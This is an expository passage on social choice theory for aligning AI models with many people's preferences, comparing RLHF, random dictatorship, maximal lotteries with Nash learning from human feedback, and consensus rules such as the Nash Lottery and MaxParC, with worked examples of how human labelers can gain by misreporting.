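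Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this works in general as long as the draw's average impact lies inside the achievable set. The condition would fail if Maya and Tom both liked the jokes, because the draw would then produce one every time, which no model with finite weights can do. The developer could still get as close as they liked. For example, a weight of 5 on irreverence already gives a joke 99.3% of the time.

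The single model matches the draw in total welfare but not necessarily on each query. Suppose the two answers to each query differ only in medical detail, and differ three times as much on the second query as on the first. Suppose also that the draw favours detail 75% of the time. A model with one weight can't choose the detailed answer 75% of the time on both queries. The weight that gives everyone the same total welfare as they would get from the draw, about 0.45, chooses it 61% of the time on the first query and 80% on the second.

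The last row of the first table shows a compromise that the draw can't produce. Maya and Tom would both do better if each gave way on the query they care less about. A rule that maximised total reported welfare would choose this compromise, but Tom could then get his ideal by claiming weights of $(-5,4)$, which would switch the model to cautious medical answers while it still wrote the jokes. Random dictatorship ignores how much people care, so it gives Tom no reason to lie, but it also can't choose the compromise. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it loses little welfare when everyone's weights are close to the average, but can lose nearly all the achievable welfare in the worst case.

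### Ordinary RLHF as a random labeler

Their most surprising result concerns RLHF in which the developer pools everyone's labels and fits a single model. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first answer. The developer adjusts the weights until no small change would improve the fit, which happens when

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\big(\mu_z-\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot\alpha_z)\big)\,\alpha_z\big]=0.$$

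Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the fitted weights. If the queries in training are distributed like the ones users will ask, we can rearrange this to get the impact of the deployed model:

$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

Pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a system that answers each query by picking one of its labelers at random and copying her choice, because both select the first answer with probability $\mu_z$.

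This becomes a random dictatorship under two more conditions. First, labelers must always choose the answer they prefer, so that $\mu_z$ is a share of votes. RLHF is then a form of voting by issues, and therefore strategyproof. Second, a labeler's share of the labels must be the same for every query. If doctors label all the medical queries, they alone decide the answers to those queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a developer sets these shares, perhaps without realising it, by choosing who labels what. A labeler who contributes twice as many labels has twice the chance of being drawn. An and Du accordingly treat the sampling of labels as part of designing the rule.

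Real labelers don't always choose the answer they prefer, so they can gain influence by choosing it more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers an answer by only 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, 5 points above an even split. If she picks it every time, she is 50 points above, so her labels on that query have ten times the effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always benefits from answering more consistently than her real preferences warrant, and that there is no point at which more consistency stops helping her.

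This exaggeration is milder than the Borda lie, since the labeler never picks the answer she likes less. If everyone exaggerated, RLHF would approach random dictatorship, and people with strong preferences would lose the extra influence that their consistency gives them when everyone is honest. Labelers who have clear preferences on every query have almost no incentive to exaggerate, because they are already nearly as consistent as they can be.

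A developer who knows who gave each label can reweight the data to get other results, including a model whose weights are the average of everyone's. Without that information, the developer can't favour particular people, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that at most one model can then reproduce the pooled choices exactly. But to reweight towards the average, the developer would have to compute the labelers' influence from their own reports, which would bring back the incentive to exaggerate that Feffer and colleagues found in averaged preference vectors.

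### Sampling, maximising and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model orders answers by Borda count, and they assume that the developer then looks for the answer with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model samples its answers according to the fitted probabilities. This difference could explain why only the first result implies an incentive to lie.

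Both results come from the same fitting condition, which makes each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins if every answer has its own feature. If the deployed model is given a random pair of answers and samples between them at the fitted probabilities, it follows the strategyproof randomised Borda rule that Brandt and colleagues describe. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer instead follows the ordinary Borda count.

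Here too, a voting rule that encourages honesty can often pass over the top-scoring option. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) points out that with three options, drawing the winner in proportion to Borda counts may pick the top scorer barely more than a third of the time.

An example shows that the explanation is right but incomplete. Ten labelers compare three answers and always pick the one they prefer. Five rank them A, B, C, four rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. A and B get 14 Borda points each and C gets 2. One of the four then misreports her ranking as B, C, A, which takes a point from A and gives it to C. Her true values are 1 for B, 0.3 for A and 0 for C. The table gives the chances of A, B and C, in that order.

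| How the model answers | If she is honest | If she lies | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a pair, samples at the fitted probabilities | 46.7%, 46.7%, 6.7% | 43.3%, 46.7%, 10.0% | falls from 0.607 to 0.597 |
| Samples from all three at the fitted probabilities | 47.4%, 47.4%, 5.3% | 42.3%, 49.6%, 8.1% | rises from 0.616 to 0.623 |
| The same at a temperature of 0.1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 16.9%, 83.1%, 0% | rises from 0.65 to 0.88 |
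| Always gives the highest-scoring answer | 50%, 50%, 0% (a tie) | 0%, 100%, 0% | rises from 0.65 to 1 |

In the first row, the lie only moves probability from A to C, as Gibbard's condition requires, so she loses. In the second row, the model chooses among all three answers at once, each with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. Lowering A's score now helps B as well, so the lie benefits anyone who values A at less than about 0.45. A chatbot is closer to the second case because it chooses among a huge number of possible answers. Sampling at the fitted probabilities therefore weakens the incentive to lie in open-ended use but doesn't remove it.

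Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Sampling divides the gaps between the answers' scores by the temperature, so lowering it makes the highest-scoring answer more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the lie benefits practically anyone who prefers B to A, however slightly. Low-temperature sampling can therefore restore most of the incentive to lie, even if the developer fitted the model as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume.

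It doesn't always do so. Maya's and Tom's two queries have no features in common, so at a low temperature their model would follow the majority of the votes on each one. Honest voting would still be best, but Tom would lose his share of the outcomes. The chance of a full medical answer would rise from 75% to 90% at a temperature of 0.5, and to almost 100% at 0.1.

Training can have the same effect before anyone changes the temperature. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. If training only maximises the reward, the model learns to give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse and restates it as a theorem about training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

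With the usual penalty, training pushes each answer's probability towards its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This equals the fitted probability only if the starting model gives the answers equal probabilities and $\beta=1$. With equal starting probabilities, the 51% answer would have a 60% chance at $\beta=0.1$ and a 98% chance at $\beta=0.01$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty that keeps the fitted probabilities. How closely a real system resembles a random labeler therefore depends on settings that developers usually choose for other reasons.

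The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues showed can be manipulated also maximise an estimate of welfare. In their two-person example, labeler 1 got her preferred answer $b$ from Pessimistic Social Welfare by pretending to dislike caution. Picking a labeler at random would give $a$ and $b$ equal chances, and the same lie would change nothing because she already votes for $b$.

### What the draw costs on real preferences

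Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the welfare loss from random dictatorship on four sets of recorded human choices. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on five features such as years of waiting. In the food data, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about who should receive donated food. The Moral Machine data describe each group at risk by 20 types of character. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared chatbot answers, and the researchers used the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses.

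The researchers fitted a vector of weights to each person's choices, then computed the welfare each rule would produce if the model had to answer the recorded queries. The table compares random dictatorship with the model that maximises total welfare. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17. The last column shows how often the fitted weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

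| Data | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are shares of the improvement over coin flips, which is the framework's measure of welfare. They grow as people disagree more, because the draw picks the minority's answer more often. If everyone cared equally about every query and every query had the average margin, the loss would be 1 minus the margin, or 34% for kidneys and 59% for the Moral Machine. The actual losses are smaller, presumably because more welfare is at stake on lopsided queries, where the draw rarely picks the unpopular answer.

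In return, random dictatorship spread welfare more evenly than the welfare-maximising model or RLHF when people's choices were nearly deterministic. On Community Alignment, though, all three methods left some annotators worse off than coin flips would have.

These figures measure the welfare lost under one strategyproof rule, and another might lose less. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and it would lose no welfare if everyone cared equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. It would leave a permanent minority with nothing, but it is probably the first rule to consider for anyone who mainly wants honest reports and high total welfare. The welfare-maximising benchmark is also generous, because it assumes honest reports from people who would have a reason to exaggerate.

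### Linear utilities, fixed features and known queries

The framework assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features, but the features can be complicated. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried adding the square of each feature, which allows, for example, the tenth year of waiting to matter less than the first. This improved predictions for 56 of 77 people in the kidney data, but leaving the squares out would have lost only about 1% of welfare. On the food and Moral Machine data, the squares made predictions worse, and on Community Alignment the results were mixed.

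The Moral Machine estimates are also unreliable, because the fitted weights predicted only 60% of held-back choices and were often confidently wrong. Their average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from calling every choice 50–50. The loss of 41.8% may therefore partly reflect noise in the estimates rather than real disagreement.

The guarantees also require a fixed set of features. They hold exactly if the developer freezes the model's internal representation of text and trains only a final layer. If training also changes the representation, or the features leave out something people care about, the guarantees become approximate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring the error to future work. For Community Alignment, they reduced each answer to 15 interpretable features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough in practice. They calculated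 each rule's effects from recorded choices and didn't train a language model to replace a lottery.

Finally, the developer has to know roughly which queries users will ask. In the example where both queries concerned medical detail, the single model matched the draw only because users asked the two equally often. If they asked only the first, the model would give the detailed answer 61% of the time instead of 75%.

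## Maximal lotteries: using chance only where majorities conflict

A majority vote on each query is strategyproof when a model has only two possible answers. With three or more, majorities can conflict. Most people may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may still prefer C to A. A maximal lottery picks the Condorcet winner with certainty if there is one, and uses chance when majorities conflict in this way. Random dictatorship uses chance whenever two people have different favourites.

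### The margin game

Suppose 100 people choose between three draft policies for a chatbot, A, B and C. Forty rank them A > B > C, 35 rank them B > C > A, and 25 rank them C > A > B. A beats B by 65 votes to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The majority-margin matrix $M$ records these results. Its entry $M(x,y)$ is the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$.

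| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| B | −30 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 20 | −50 | 0 |

Now imagine a game in which two players each name a policy without knowing the other's choice. The first player's policy picks the row, the second player's picks the column, and the second player pays the first the number in that cell (or collects it, if the number is negative). The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. As in rock, paper, scissors, a player who always names the same policy will lose to an opponent who notices, so it is better to choose by chance. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities $p$ that never loses on average, whatever lottery $q$ the opponent uses:

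$$\sum_{x,y}p(x)\,M(x,y)\,q(y)\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every lottery } q.$$

In this example, the lottery must break even against each of the three policies:

$$20\,p_C=30\,p_B,\qquad 30\,p_A=50\,p_C,\qquad 50\,p_B=20\,p_A.$$

The solution is 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. In any cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the fewest first choices but a better chance than B, because A beats B by a larger margin than C beats A.

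Brandl and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. They note that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a maximal lottery efficiently. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games guarantees that at least one maximal lottery always exists, and there is exactly one if the number of voters is odd.

If C's 25 supporters ranked the policies C, B, A instead, the reports would match the earlier random dictatorship example, where B is the Condorcet winner. A player who always named B could never lose, so the maximal lottery would pick B for certain. Random dictatorship gives the same probabilities in both cases because it uses only first choices.

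Hoang (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, studies a variant that ignores the size of each majority. Every win counts as 1 and every loss as −1, so each option in a cycle of three has a one-third chance of being chosen. In one of his examples, x beats y, y beats three near-identical versions of z, and each version of z beats x, while the three versions beat one another in a cycle. The lottery gives x and y one-third each and divides the last third equally among the versions of z. People therefore can't improve a proposal's chances by submitting it several times.

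Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, use maximal lotteries to compare AI systems, with each test task as a voter. They checked whether nine voting methods elect the Condorcet winner, are unaffected by duplicates, and still choose an option when two groups of voters that would each choose it vote together. Only maximal lotteries did all three, and no deterministic rule can do both the first and the third.

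### Nash learning from human feedback

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models towards maximal lotteries instead of the Borda count. It shows that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), can do this. Munos and colleagues introduced NLHF in 2023.

NLHF doesn't give each answer a score. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that a person prefers the first. The language model's policy $\pi$ then learns to do as well as possible against the strongest opposing policy $\pi'$:

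$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,P(y\succ y')\,\pi'(y').$$

This produces a maximal lottery because the game with preference probabilities has the same solution as the game with margins. If 65% of people prefer A to B, A's margin is 65% − 35% = 30%, which is $2P-1$ with $P = 0.65$. Doubling every payoff in a game and subtracting 1 doesn't change which strategy is best. If people like two answers equally, each answer should get half a win from them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that this happens automatically if indifferent raters choose at random.

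The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, which had to name its favourite colour. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colours and a simulated voter at random and recorded which colour the voter preferred. They trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with a self-play method from the NLHF family.

| Simulated voters | RLHF | Maximal-lottery method |
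|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five, choosing between red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a cycle | Green, always | Each colour about 33% of the time |

In the first row, three of the five voters rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Removing green, which every voter ranks below red, switches the RLHF model from red to blue. In the third row, all three colours have the same Borda count, so RLHF produced green by accident.

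These experiments confirm that each method follows its intended voting rule, but they involve three one-word answers and no human raters. The set-up also favoured the maximal-lottery method, which could look up the share of votes for each pair in the data, whereas RLHF had to learn a reward model. The RLHF copy also had no penalty for moving away from its starting point, which made it more likely to settle on a single colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used real text, in which an AI judge preferred summaries from NLHF-type methods to those from RLHF. Those studies measured the quality of summaries, not how the methods handle disagreement.

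Halpern and colleagues agree that NLHF coincides with a maximal lottery, but only for a single prompt with a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In open-ended use, developers approximate it by training the model against its own earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues say the method has the best worst-case welfare guarantee available from anonymous comparisons. Exact duplicates of an answer leave the lottery unchanged, but they warn that near-duplicates can change it, however similar they are. This matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

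The penalty also makes the outcome less certain. In the earlier example of 100 people, B is the Condorcet winner. If the starting model gives the three policies equal probabilities and the penalty has a strength of 0.1, the trained model picks B about 70% of the time, A 20% and C 10%.

### Lying in a cycle

Neither Maura-Rivero and colleagues nor Halpern and colleagues examine whether raters would have a reason to lie. In theory, raters must sometimes have one, because maximal lotteries always elect the Condorcet winner, and Brandt and colleagues' proof shows that no strategyproof rule can do so with three or more options.

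The smallest example has three voters, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the lottery gives each option a one-third chance. If the second voter reports C, B, A instead, C beats both of the others and wins for certain. Suppose she values B at 1, C at $c$ and A at 0. Her expected utility is $(1+c)/3$ if she is honest and $c$ if she lies, so she gains by lying whenever C is worth more than half as much to her as B.

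In a larger group, voters can benefit from lying even if they don't change who wins any majority vote. Suppose some of B's 35 supporters in the first example report C, B, A. Each of them narrows B's margin over C by 2, which lowers A's probability because it is proportional to that margin.

| B's supporters who lie | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 49.0% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
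| 10 | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 26 or more | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A single liar makes her worst option less likely and both of the others more likely, so she gains however much she values her second choice, C. She only has to lie about which of her two favourite options she prefers. She needs to know that there is a cycle and which way it runs, but not the margins. If too many of B's supporters lie, though, B has no chance of winning.

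A's and C's supporters can do the same. An A supporter who reports B, A, C makes C less likely, and a C supporter who reports A, C, B makes B less likely. If all 100 people swap their top two options, the cycle reverses and the lottery becomes 20% for A, 30% for B and 50% for C. C, which has the fewest sincere first choices, is then the most likely to win, and A's supporters are worse off than if everyone had been honest.

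Hoang's variant removes this temptation for individuals in a large group. It ignores the size of majorities, so each policy keeps its one-third chance as long as fewer than 25 of B's supporters lie. Developers may sometimes use this variant without intending to. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Running NLHF on such data would produce Hoang's lottery, though training would then treat a 51–49 split the same as a 75–25 one.

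With few voters, a lie can have a large effect. In their work on pairwise-comparison preferences, Brandt and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. The maximal lottery gives A a 60% chance and B and C 20% each. If one of the voters who prefer B reports C, A, B instead, the chance of A, her worst option, falls to 20%, and the chance of C, her second choice, rises to 60%. The chance of B stays at 20%.

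Such a lie counts as manipulation even under the lenient standard, which requires the voter to gain under every utility function that fits their true ranking. Switching to a similar rule wouldn't help. According to *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, no rule that depends only on majority margins can prevent all such manipulation if it always elects the Condorcet winner and never picks an option when everyone prefers another.

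### When there is a Condorcet winner

The rule gives much better protection when one option beats all the others. Hoang proves that no individual can then gain by lying, if people compare lotteries by which is more likely to produce the result they prefer. His lottery is the only rule with this guarantee in a certain class of rules based on pairwise comparisons.

A similar argument works when the size of majorities counts. Suppose $x$ is the Condorcet winner and one voter lies. The new lottery must at least break even against $x$ according to the new reports. The options she prefers to $x$ still lose to $x$, because she already ranked them above it and can't help them further. If an option she likes less than $x$ had lost to $x$ by one vote, she can make it win by one vote. So the new lottery can break even only if it is at least as likely to pick something she likes less than $x$ as something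 she likes more. If $x$ beats every other option by three votes or more, she can't change the result.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose three voters rank the options ABC, CAB and BAC, from best to worst. A wins because it beats each other option by two votes to one. If the third voter instead reports BCA, she creates a cycle, and each option gets a one-third chance of winning. By Hoang's standard she gains nothing, because she is as likely to get an option she likes less than A as one she likes more. But if she values B at 1, A at 0.3 and C at 0, her expected utility rises from 0.3 to 0.43.

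A voter can therefore gain by breaking up a consensus if she values her second choice at less than half her favourite, and by creating one if she values it at more than half. She gains from neither lie only if her second choice lies exactly halfway between her best and worst options. Lederer shows that if everyone's utilities are evenly spaced in this way, a rule for three options is strategyproof if it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise gives every option an equal chance. With four or more options, he finds that, apart from cases that treat the options asymmetrically, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is strategyproof, even if everyone with the same ranking also has the same utilities.

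Brandt and colleagues reach similar conclusions using Hoang's way of comparing lotteries. With suitable tie-breaking, no individual can gain by lying under maximal lotteries if either the honest result or the result of the lie is certain. Nobody gains by abstaining either. But in the five-voter example, both results are lotteries, and the voter gains by lying. With at least four options and an odd number of voters, five or more, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner sometimes lets a voter gain by lying, by this standard.

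Groups are harder to deter from strategic voting than individuals, and Hoang proves that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can deter every group. In the 100-person example where B is the Condorcet winner, C's 25 supporters rank the policies C, B, A. If they all move A up to second place, their reports produce exactly the cycle at the start of this section, and C's chance of being chosen rises from zero to 30%. They gain if they value B at less than 0.375 on a scale where C is worth 1 and A is worth 0. The developer would see a three-way conflict and could not tell that honest reports would have produced no cycle.

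If the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, as they might be for the strictness of a safety filter, Hoang's lottery also resists manipulation by groups. So does the median, but it requires the designer to specify where the options lie on the line and reject rankings that don't fit, which Hoang's rule does not. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) considers the case where voters may submit any combination of rankings that has a Condorcet winner, and only those. With an odd number of voters, electing that winner is then strategyproof. Every other strategyproof rule that lets every option win is either a dictatorship or a random mixture of dictatorships, and the mixture can also include the Condorcet rule. Tighter restrictions on the rankings allow more strategyproof rules. With single-peaked preferences, for example, choosing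 the second-lowest reported favourite is also strategyproof.

Maximal lotteries are therefore most promising for choosing between a few options when one is likely to beat the others by a wide margin, such as a handful of draft policies. They offer much less protection against strategic voting when a model writes free text. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that one answer will rarely beat every other possible answer, but they argue that it is enough for the model to draw from the smallest group of answers that each beat everything outside the group. That is a reasonable standard for quality, but raters still have an incentive to lie about the answers within the group. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2022 result that when no option wins or ties every majority vote, somebody can usually gain by lying.

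The penalty used in training weakens the protection further, because the model no longer chooses the Condorcet winner with certainty. In the case where the penalty reduced B's probability to about 70%, a C supporter who values B at only 0.1 would gain slightly by ranking A second, even though B beats A by 20 votes.

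## Lotteries designed to reward compromise

When a majority agrees on a favourite, maximal lotteries always elect it, because it is the Condorcet winner, and the minority has no influence on the result. Random dictatorship gives the minority its share of the winning probability, but voters have no reason to vote for a compromise, even one that everyone prefers to a random draw among voters' favourites.

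Suppose 100 people choose between three draft policies for a chatbot. Fifty-five favour A, which is worth 1 to them and 0 to the others. The other 45 favour B, which is worth 1 to them and 0 to the 55. Everyone values the third draft, C, at 0.8. Under random dictatorship, A's supporters expect 0.55 and B's supporters 0.45, so all 100 would be better off with C. But an agreement to name C would be hard to keep, because each person could gain a little by naming their favourite instead.

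| Rule | Result | Each A supporter | Each B supporter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Highest total rating, honest voters | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Highest total rating, strategic voters | A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Random dictatorship | A 55%, B 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.505 |
| The rules below, if voters cooperate | C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Adding up ratings selects the compromise only if people rate the options honestly. A's supporters can rate C at 0, and A then beats C by 55 points to 45 even if all of B's supporters rate C at 1.

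### A consensus ballot with a draw behind it

Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, use a random draw as a fall-back. Each voter names an option she would accept as a consensus on one ballot and her favourite on a second, fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the organisers draw one fall-back ballot at random, and the option on it wins.

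The draw gives both groups a reason to accept C, which is worth 0.8 to each of them. Refusing it would leave A's supporters with an expected 0.55 and B's supporters with 0.45. If the fall-back were a majority vote, A's supporters would refuse C because A would win. The draw only encourages compromise if everyone prefers the compromise to the draw. If C were worth 0.5 to everybody, A's supporters would refuse it. In a group split 90 to 10, the compromise would have to be worth more than 0.9 to the majority, so a small minority can only extract small concessions.

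A voter always does best to name her true favourite on the fall-back ballot, for the same reason as under random dictatorship. Her best consensus ballot depends on what others do. If everyone names their own favourite on the consensus ballot, no single voter can bring about C by changing hers, so the group can get stuck with the draw.

Heitzig and Simmons therefore consider voters who can talk and coordinate. They assume that everyone fills in the fall-back ballot honestly, and that at least one option is better than the draw for somebody and worse for nobody. They look for stable plans, in which no group of voters could change its ballots to benefit one member without hurting another. They prove that under every such plan the voters agree unanimously, and only on options that nobody considers worse than the draw. In the 55–45 example, that leaves only C. When there are several acceptable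 compromises, the theorem doesn't determine which one wins.

The obvious weakness is that a single refusal brings back the draw.

### The Nash Lottery

Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, study two rules that ask for ratings from 0 to 100 and don't require everybody to agree. The Nash Lottery chooses the probabilities $p_x$ that maximise

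$$\sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_x r_{ix}\,p_x\Big),$$

where $r_{ix}$ is voter $i$'s rating of option $x$. The inner sum is the voter's expected rating, so the rule maximises the product of everybody's expected ratings. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory (which philosophers have also proposed for disputes between moral theories), with winning probability as the thing to bargain over. Without the logarithm, the rule would simply pick the option with the highest total rating. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the rule avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing.

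If both groups rate their favourite at 100 and everything else at 0, the result is the same as random dictatorship. If they honestly rate C at 80, C wins for certain. To see how low the ratings can go before C loses some of its probability, suppose A's supporters rate C at $r$, and move a small probability $\varepsilon$ from C to A. The logarithm rises by about $(100/r-1)\varepsilon$ for each A supporter and falls by $\varepsilon$ for each B supporter. The move doesn't increase the total if

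$$55\Big(\frac{100}{r}-1\Big)\le 45,$$

which means $r\ge 55$. Similarly, B's supporters must rate C at 45 or more.

A group can therefore gain by understating its rating of C if the other group rates honestly. If B's supporters rate C at 80 and A's supporters rate it at 21, the rule gives A about a 43% chance of winning and C 57%. A's supporters then get 0.89 instead of 0.8, and B's supporters drop to 0.46. But if both groups rate C at 21, C has no chance of winning and the result is again a random draw between A and B.

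Suppose instead that A's supporters rate C at 55 and B's supporters rate it at 45. C still wins, by a tie-break, and neither group can gain by changing its ratings. B's supporters make up 45% of the voters and rate B at 100, so the rule always gives them an expected rating of at least 45. If $b$ and $c$ are the probabilities that B and C win, then $100b+45c\ge45$, or $b\ge0.45(1-c)$. The utility of A's supporters is $1-b-0.2c$, so it can't exceed $0.55+0.25c$. This is at most 0.8, which they already get when C wins. The same argument applies to B's supporters.

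Heitzig and Simmons work this out for two groups of equal size, which both rate the compromise at 50, in their 2020 preprint *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. They offer only a conjecture for more than two groups or groups of unequal size. Voters would also need to know how big each group is to find the right ratings.

The Nash Lottery can respond strangely to changes in the ratings. In *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons give an example with two voters, who rate A, B and C at 6, 0, 2 and at 0, 12, 9. The rule gives A a 25% chance of winning and C a 75% chance. If the first voter raises her rating of A to 12, C's chance falls to zero and B, her least favourite, gets a 50% chance. The result is also harder for voters to check because calculating it takes a computer.

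### MaxParC

The second rule, Maximal Partial Consensus or MaxParC, builds on a simpler one in which voters mark the options they approve of, the organisers draw one ballot at random, and the most widely approved option on that ballot wins. If all 100 people approve C as well as their own favourite, C is certain to win. But if ten of B's supporters withdraw their approval of C, C has a 90% chance of winning and B has a 10% chance. B's supporters then get 0.82 on average, and A's supporters get 0.72. The ten who withdrew are free-riding on everyone else's willingness to compromise.

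MaxParC lets voters make their approval conditional. A rating of $r$ means "I approve this option if fewer than $r$% of voters don't approve it". A voter who rates an option 0 never approves it, and one who rates it 100 always does. The organisers then work out the winner in three steps.

1. For each option, sort the ballots from the lowest rating to the highest.
2. Find the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That voter and everyone after her approve the option.
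3. Draw one ballot. Among the options that voter approves, the one with the most approvals wins, and total ratings break ties.

Suppose five voters rate an option at 0, 10, 30, 50 and 90. The percentages of ballots before each voter are 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Only the last voter approves the option, because only her rating exceeds the percentage before her. If the second voter raises her rating from 10 to 30, her rating exceeds the 20% before her, so she and the three voters after her approve. Heitzig and colleagues took this idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of how people join a crowd once enough others have.

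In the 55–45 example, everyone can rate C at 1, meaning they will back it only if nobody holds out. All 100 then approve C, and it wins. If one person drops her rating to 0, 1% of voters are holding out, so nobody else's condition is met and every ballot goes back to its owner's favourite. If the others kept backing C, her favourite would gain a 1% chance of winning, but she gets the 55–45 draw instead.

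A rating of 1 leaves no room for carelessness, though. One person who forgets to rate C destroys the compromise for everybody. A higher rating tolerates more holdouts. Heitzig and Simmons suggest in their 2020 preprint that a cautious voter could rate a compromise at

$$100\left(1-\frac{u(\text{draw})}{u(\text{compromise})}\right),$$

where $u$ is her expected utility. This is about 31 for A's supporters and 44 for B's. If fewer than 31% hold out, C keeps more than a 69% chance, so A's supporters still do at least as well as in the draw. But if everyone votes this way, 30 of B's supporters can hold out without breaking the agreement. The result is C with 70% and B with 30%, which gives B's supporters 0.86 and A's supporters only 0.56. No rating protects fully against both free-riders and accidents.

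Voters may also disagree about which compromise to accept. Suppose there is a fourth draft that A's supporters value at 0.9 and B's supporters at 0.6. Both groups prefer it to the draw, but A's supporters prefer it to C, while B's supporters prefer C. If everyone gives C and the new draft positive ratings, the one with the higher total wins, so each group has a reason to exaggerate. B's supporters could also rate the new draft at 0, hoping that A's supporters will accept C. A's supporters could do the same to C, and either group gets the compromise it prefers if the other gives way.

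### When only some people agree

MaxParC can support a compromise even when some voters reject it. Suppose that 20 of B's 45 supporters now value only another draft, D, which nobody else values. C is still worth 0.8 to the other 80 people, who can rate it at 21, just high enough to support it despite the 20 holdouts. MaxParC then gives C an 80% chance and D 20%. A's and B's supporters each get 0.64, compared with 0.55 and 0.25 in the draw, and D's supporters get 0.2 either way.

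Heitzig and colleagues call C a partial consensus here. They argue that no deterministic rule could let the 80 secure a chance for C without making the votes of the other 20 irrelevant. The two-ballot rule can't do this either, because it requires everyone to agree.

Suppose there is also a draft E, a full consensus that everyone values at 0.7. If all 100 people rate E at 1 and C at 0, E wins for certain. A's and B's supporters have no reason to switch back to C, because an 80% chance of C is worth only 0.64 to them.

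If E were worth only 0.6, no group could gain by rejecting it alone. The 55 A supporters, for example, would get 0.55. But A's and B's supporters could both gain by rejecting E together and agreeing on C. Electing E would then be a Nash equilibrium between the groups, because no group could gain by changing its ballots alone. But it would not be a *strong* Nash equilibrium, which requires that no combination of groups can change its ballots so that all of them gain.

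### Equilibrium honesty and dominant-strategy honesty

Under random dictatorship, a voter can safely name her favourite whatever others do. None of the rules in this section is strategyproof in this way, because they all treat voters alike and elect any option that everyone likes best, and theorems of Gibbard and Hylland show that random dictatorship is the only strategyproof rule with both properties. The rules here guarantee only that certain ballots are stable once voters expect one another to use them.

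| Rule | Full consensus | Partial consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Two ballots with a draw | Proof that no group can gain, given honest fall-back ballots | None |
| Nash Lottery | Proof of a Nash equilibrium for two equal groups; strong equilibrium is a conjecture | The same, with a third group outside the agreement |
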